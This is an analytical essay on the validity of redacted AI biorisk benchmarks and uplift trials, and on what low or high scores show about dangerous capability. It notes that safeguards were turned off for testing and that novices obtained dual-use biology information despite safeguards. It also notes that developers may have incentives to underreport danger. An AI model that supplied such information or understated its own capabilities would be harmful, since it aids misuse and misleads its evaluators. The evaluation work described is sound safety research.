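In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and an evaluator gives all 100 an intact test and two redacted ones. One redaction removes facts needed to solve the problems, and the other leaves answers that are easy to guess.

| Test | Dangerous models with high scores | Harmless models with high scores | Dangerous share of low scorers | Dangerous share of high scorers |
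|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 19 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 1 of 65 (2%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |
| Redacted, needed facts missing | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 12 of 88 (14%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Redacted, answers guessable | 19 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before any test. If the test is missing facts needed to answer the questions, a low score reduces that chance only to 14%, because most dangerous models fail too. A high score is stronger evidence of danger than it would be on the intact test. If the answers are guessable, a low score is still reassuring, but a high score raises the chance only to 28%. When a test has both flaws, high and low scores can both provide almost no evidence.

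*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) on measuring how much models help people do harm, argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. On the intact test above, clearing every low scorer lets through one dangerous model for every 64 harmless ones. That is a good policy unless a missed danger is more than 64 times as bad as a false alarm. On the test with missing facts, the policy is good only if a missed danger is no more than about six times as bad, and for a weapon that could kill many people it is surely worse than that.

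### Does the edited item need the same ability?

Test writers often avoid the microbes best known as weapons and ask about safer ones. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) says this may misrepresent what a model can do. For example, there is less public information about laboratory work with the plague bacterium than with *E. coli*, but a lot about the plague bacterium's history as a weapon. Questions about the dangerous microbe could therefore be easier or harder for a model than questions about its substitute.

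Ackerman and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons. One version names a bacterium where a prompt needs one, and another has "[Bacteria X]" instead. Users replace this placeholder with a real name before the test, so the model receives a complete prompt. This keeps the names out of the published file without changing the test, but it protects nothing else. Ackerman and colleagues also supply no model answers, which leaves less for an attacker to study.

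Ackerman and colleagues tried the benchmark on one open model, whose name they withheld. The model answered prompts that used the bacteria chosen during development, and also prompts that used three of the most dangerous species, assigned at random. Comparing the two sets of answers could have shown directly whether changing the microbe affects how well a model does, but they pooled the answers and did not publish separate scores.

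A substitute topic may work if it is close enough to the hazardous one, and Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment gives a rough idea of how close. Removing hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B barely changed its score on college biology but greatly lowered its score on general virology. An evaluator using general virology as the substitute would have noticed the loss of hazardous knowledge. However, Li and colleagues consider the drop in virology a defect of their method, which removed more than they intended. A more precise method would spare general virology, and a virology test would then miss the loss too.

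### When the direction of the edit effect is enough

An evaluator who doesn't know how much an edit changed the score can still draw some conclusions from the direction of the change. If the edit can't have raised the score, the model would do at least as well on the intact items, so a high score can support the conclusion that the model has the dangerous capability. A low score can support the conclusion that the model lacks it, provided the edit can't have lowered the score.

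Unfortunately, most redactions remove information and so tend to lower scores, which is the wrong direction for clearing a model. The evaluator then needs a limit on the damage. If the edit costs the model at most *m* points,

intact score ≤ edited score + *m*

If the threshold is 60% and *m* is 15 points, the evaluator should clear only models that score below 45% on the edited test.

One edit can both raise and lower the score, so even the direction of its net effect may be unclear. Guessing and fewer refusals push the score up, and the evaluator can reduce these effects by using open-ended questions and turning off the safeguards. The evaluator can then set the limit *m* by running the model under test on both versions of a sample of items, as in calibration.

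### Do the remaining items represent the dropped ones?

If the writers dropped a share *d* of the items, the bias in the average is

score on kept items − score on all items = *d* × (score on kept items − score on dropped items)

The bias is small when *d* is small. The earlier version of WMDP kept 1,520 biology questions and left out 122 as too sensitive, so *d* was 7.4%. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the public questions, so its score on the full set had to be between 60.6% (if it got all 122 wrong) and 68.1% (if it got all 122 right). It did about as well on the 122 omitted questions as on the public ones.

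But an average score can be nearly right and still not show how dangerous a model is. Suppose an attack has four steps, a model gets each of the first three right 90% of the time, and the test writers dropped every item about the fourth. The model scores 90%, but if the steps are independent, its chance of getting all four right could be anywhere from zero to 73%, depending on how well it does the fourth.

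In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize existing benchmarks as too coarse in how they treat threats. They imagine a model that gets a reassuringly low score because it fails 75% of the questions, but whose correct answers to the other 25% add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. They also point out that 10 or 20 questions may all depend on one underlying ability, so a small improvement in that ability looks like a large one.

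Their remedy is to organise prompts by the parts of an attack, from nine broad categories down to specific tasks, and to report results at each level. If items were dropped, readers could also see which tasks had lost most of their questions, but not how the model would have answered them.

It is uncertain how much variation between categories an overall average hides. In the pilot, the model did about equally well across the categories, so a single average would have lost little, though one model is weak evidence. The published results are also inconsistent. One measure counts an answer as worrying if experts rated it either unsafe or both accurate and complete. On that measure, the overall share above the lower threshold is 47.6%, but the shares for the nine categories range from 75.9% to 94.4%, which can't average 47.6%. The pilot's grading scale would give 47.6% an F and 75.9% a C.

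### Did the model try?

A low score helps rule out a dangerous capability only if the model attempted the items. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used a version of Claude without safeguards, because the company wanted to know the most the model could do.

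A test with the safeguards on can underestimate the real risk, even though the public never gets the model without them. A benchmark item usually ends at the first refusal, but a determined person can rephrase the question or try another model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people without biology training access to several models, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could also serve harmful purposes, though these are self-reports.

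### Would misuse require this ability?

Li and colleagues and Epoch AI both treat low scores as more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the steps of an attack. In 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI described low scores on biology benchmarks as reassuring and high scores as "highly ambiguous".

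This advice is sensible for intact items. But when a redaction removes facts needed to answer an item, capable models get low scores too, which weakens the evidence that both consider reliable. WMDP largely avoids this problem because its proxy items are complete questions. Evaluators who remove parts of dangerous items can't justify the same confidence in low scores that WMDP expresses.

Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, a general set of biology research tasks that includes ProtocolQA. The virology test covers the practical know-how needed to produce a virus, while WMDP's questions often read like a science quiz. ProtocolQA's protocols contain planted errors, but a real attacker could look up the correct versions. If Epoch AI is right, the most informative items may also be the ones that redaction damages most, because troubleshooting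 questions usually depend on the details of what somebody did in the laboratory.

In Ackerman and colleagues' view, misuse requires different abilities from different attackers. A small group of extremists may need help obtaining any harmful microbe, while a state may want help with mass production or creating a new one. Some of the work, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection, isn't biology. A model could fail an expert-level virology test and still give a beginner useful advice. Ackerman and colleagues consider low-skilled attackers both more likely to attempt an attack and more likely to benefit from a model, so testing with only hard questions may clear a model that could help them.

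One way to settle whether a proxy item is good enough is to see how well it predicts something else. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks along several dimensions and calculating how similar they are. A proxy would then have to predict performance on tasks within a set distance before anyone extended the findings to less similar ones. Their example of a passing mark is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for:

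R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

"Out-of-sample" means that the scores used in this check played no part in fitting the prediction.

An R² of 0.25 is a low standard for judging a model safe. If models' scores on the target task have a standard deviation of 20 points, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 17 points (20 × √0.75). A model with a predicted score of 45% would then have about a one in five chance of actually scoring above 60%. A proxy that only just meets this standard can therefore justify little more than further testing. Vaccaro and colleagues offer 0.25 only as an example, and most proxies in use have not been checked this way.

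A high R² wouldn't validate the old threshold either. If an edit lowers every model's score by exactly 8 points, the prediction is still perfect, but every raw score is 8 points too low to compare with that threshold. Since nobody can try the most dangerous task, the last step, from the proxy to real misuse, will always be an extrapolation.

### From written answers to laboratory work

The best public check on that last step is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models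 ran without safety classifiers. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves.

The main outcome was success on all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The team had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

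Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without (p = 0.059). A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

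A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a dangerous effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance on the smallest effect worth worrying about, such as a fivefold improvement, and then testing whether the data exclude it. The upper end of the main interval is 2.62, so the trial excludes a fivefold gain for these people, models and tasks. It doesn't exclude a doubling, which might matter a great deal if many people were trying.

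The trial casts doubt on rule-ins based on written tests. Hong and colleagues had chosen models with strong benchmark results, including on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the leading model scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. Yet novices who used such models were no more likely to complete the core tasks. The trial provides much weaker evidence about rule-outs, because none of its models had scored low. It also involved no redacted items, so it bears only on the fifth premise.

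The gap may have come partly from how participants used the models. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On biology tasks that people could do at a computer, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even on these tasks, the models often did better alone than with a novice. A more skilled user might therefore get more out of the same model, both in the laboratory and at a computer.

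In their September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares conclude that models have so far helped more with digital work than with physical work. But they warn against comparing the studies' estimates directly, because the tasks were so different. They also report a counterargument that studies like Hong and colleagues' understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people think. Hong and colleagues' trial provides some support for this, since many more people than expected succeeded at growing cells without a model. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, everyone did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks, and the model gave no apparent advantage.

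Hong and colleagues don't present their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their job easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, and the models are now more than a year old.

### Redacted public tests or intact private ones?

Testing intact items under restricted access makes the first two premises unnecessary, since nobody has edited anything. The third is easier to defend because the test writers can keep the most sensitive questions. This is a large advantage for a rule-out, which depends on models scoring low because they lack the capability.

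Keeping test questions private also has drawbacks. Li and colleagues point out that private tests often cover only a few specific routes to misuse, so a low score doesn't guarantee safety on the others. Outsiders also can't check the questions. Epoch AI notes that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport danger, because finding it means extra safety work. It would put more trust in outside testers such as AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. But outside testers may not get access to a model before its release.

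Public tests are better than private ones for comparing models. Epoch AI found that researchers rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's private test, while anyone can run a public benchmark on every model. If an edit lowers every model's score by about the same amount, a redacted public test can still show which model is strongest and how fast scores are rising.

Redacted and intact tests are more useful together. A high score on a redacted test with open answers is a good reason to run the intact version, even if the redaction is crude. A low score isn't a good reason to skip the intact version unless paired runs have put a limit on how much the editing could have lowered the score. Nearly every leading model would then need the intact test, which is private and expensive, so redaction saves less work than it might seem to.

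### What developers disclose

Readers outside a company can judge these premises only if the company reports how it ran the test. In 2025, Epoch AI found that most descriptions of private biology tests gave too little detail to show what the tests measured. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, people who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score. That would be 125%, but the published account didn't state whether scores could exceed 100%. Epoch AI doubted that fear of leaking hazardous information explained omissions like this, since knowing the range of possible scores wouldn't help an attacker.

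OpenAI keeps a change log for its GPT-6 Astra system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests. On September 22, 2026, it recorded there that it had revised the model's HealthBench results because the earlier evaluations were misconfigured. HealthBench doesn't test hazardous capabilities, but a developer could use the same kind of log to record a switch from intact to edited test items.

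The table of contents of a catastrophic-risk report from Anthropic includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can at least see that something is missing, but the entry doesn't include the appendix's subject, so it isn't evidence that the company edited any test items.

Developers may also argue by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If such an argument rests on an edited test, it works only if the edit didn't lower the newer model's score more than the older one's.

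Benchmark scores may carry less weight in decisions about the most advanced threats. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's outside review of the public evidence pointed out that this conclusion depended heavily on evaluations requiring a lot of human work. Redaction would matter less to such a decision if the people involved could see the intact material.

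These examples don't show how often developers edit hazardous items, or how many of the 2026 system cards report such edits. To judge a rule-out, a reader would need to know how many items the developer edited and dropped, how many the model refused, and the largest fall in score among models tested on both versions. A developer could publish these figures without revealing what any question was about.
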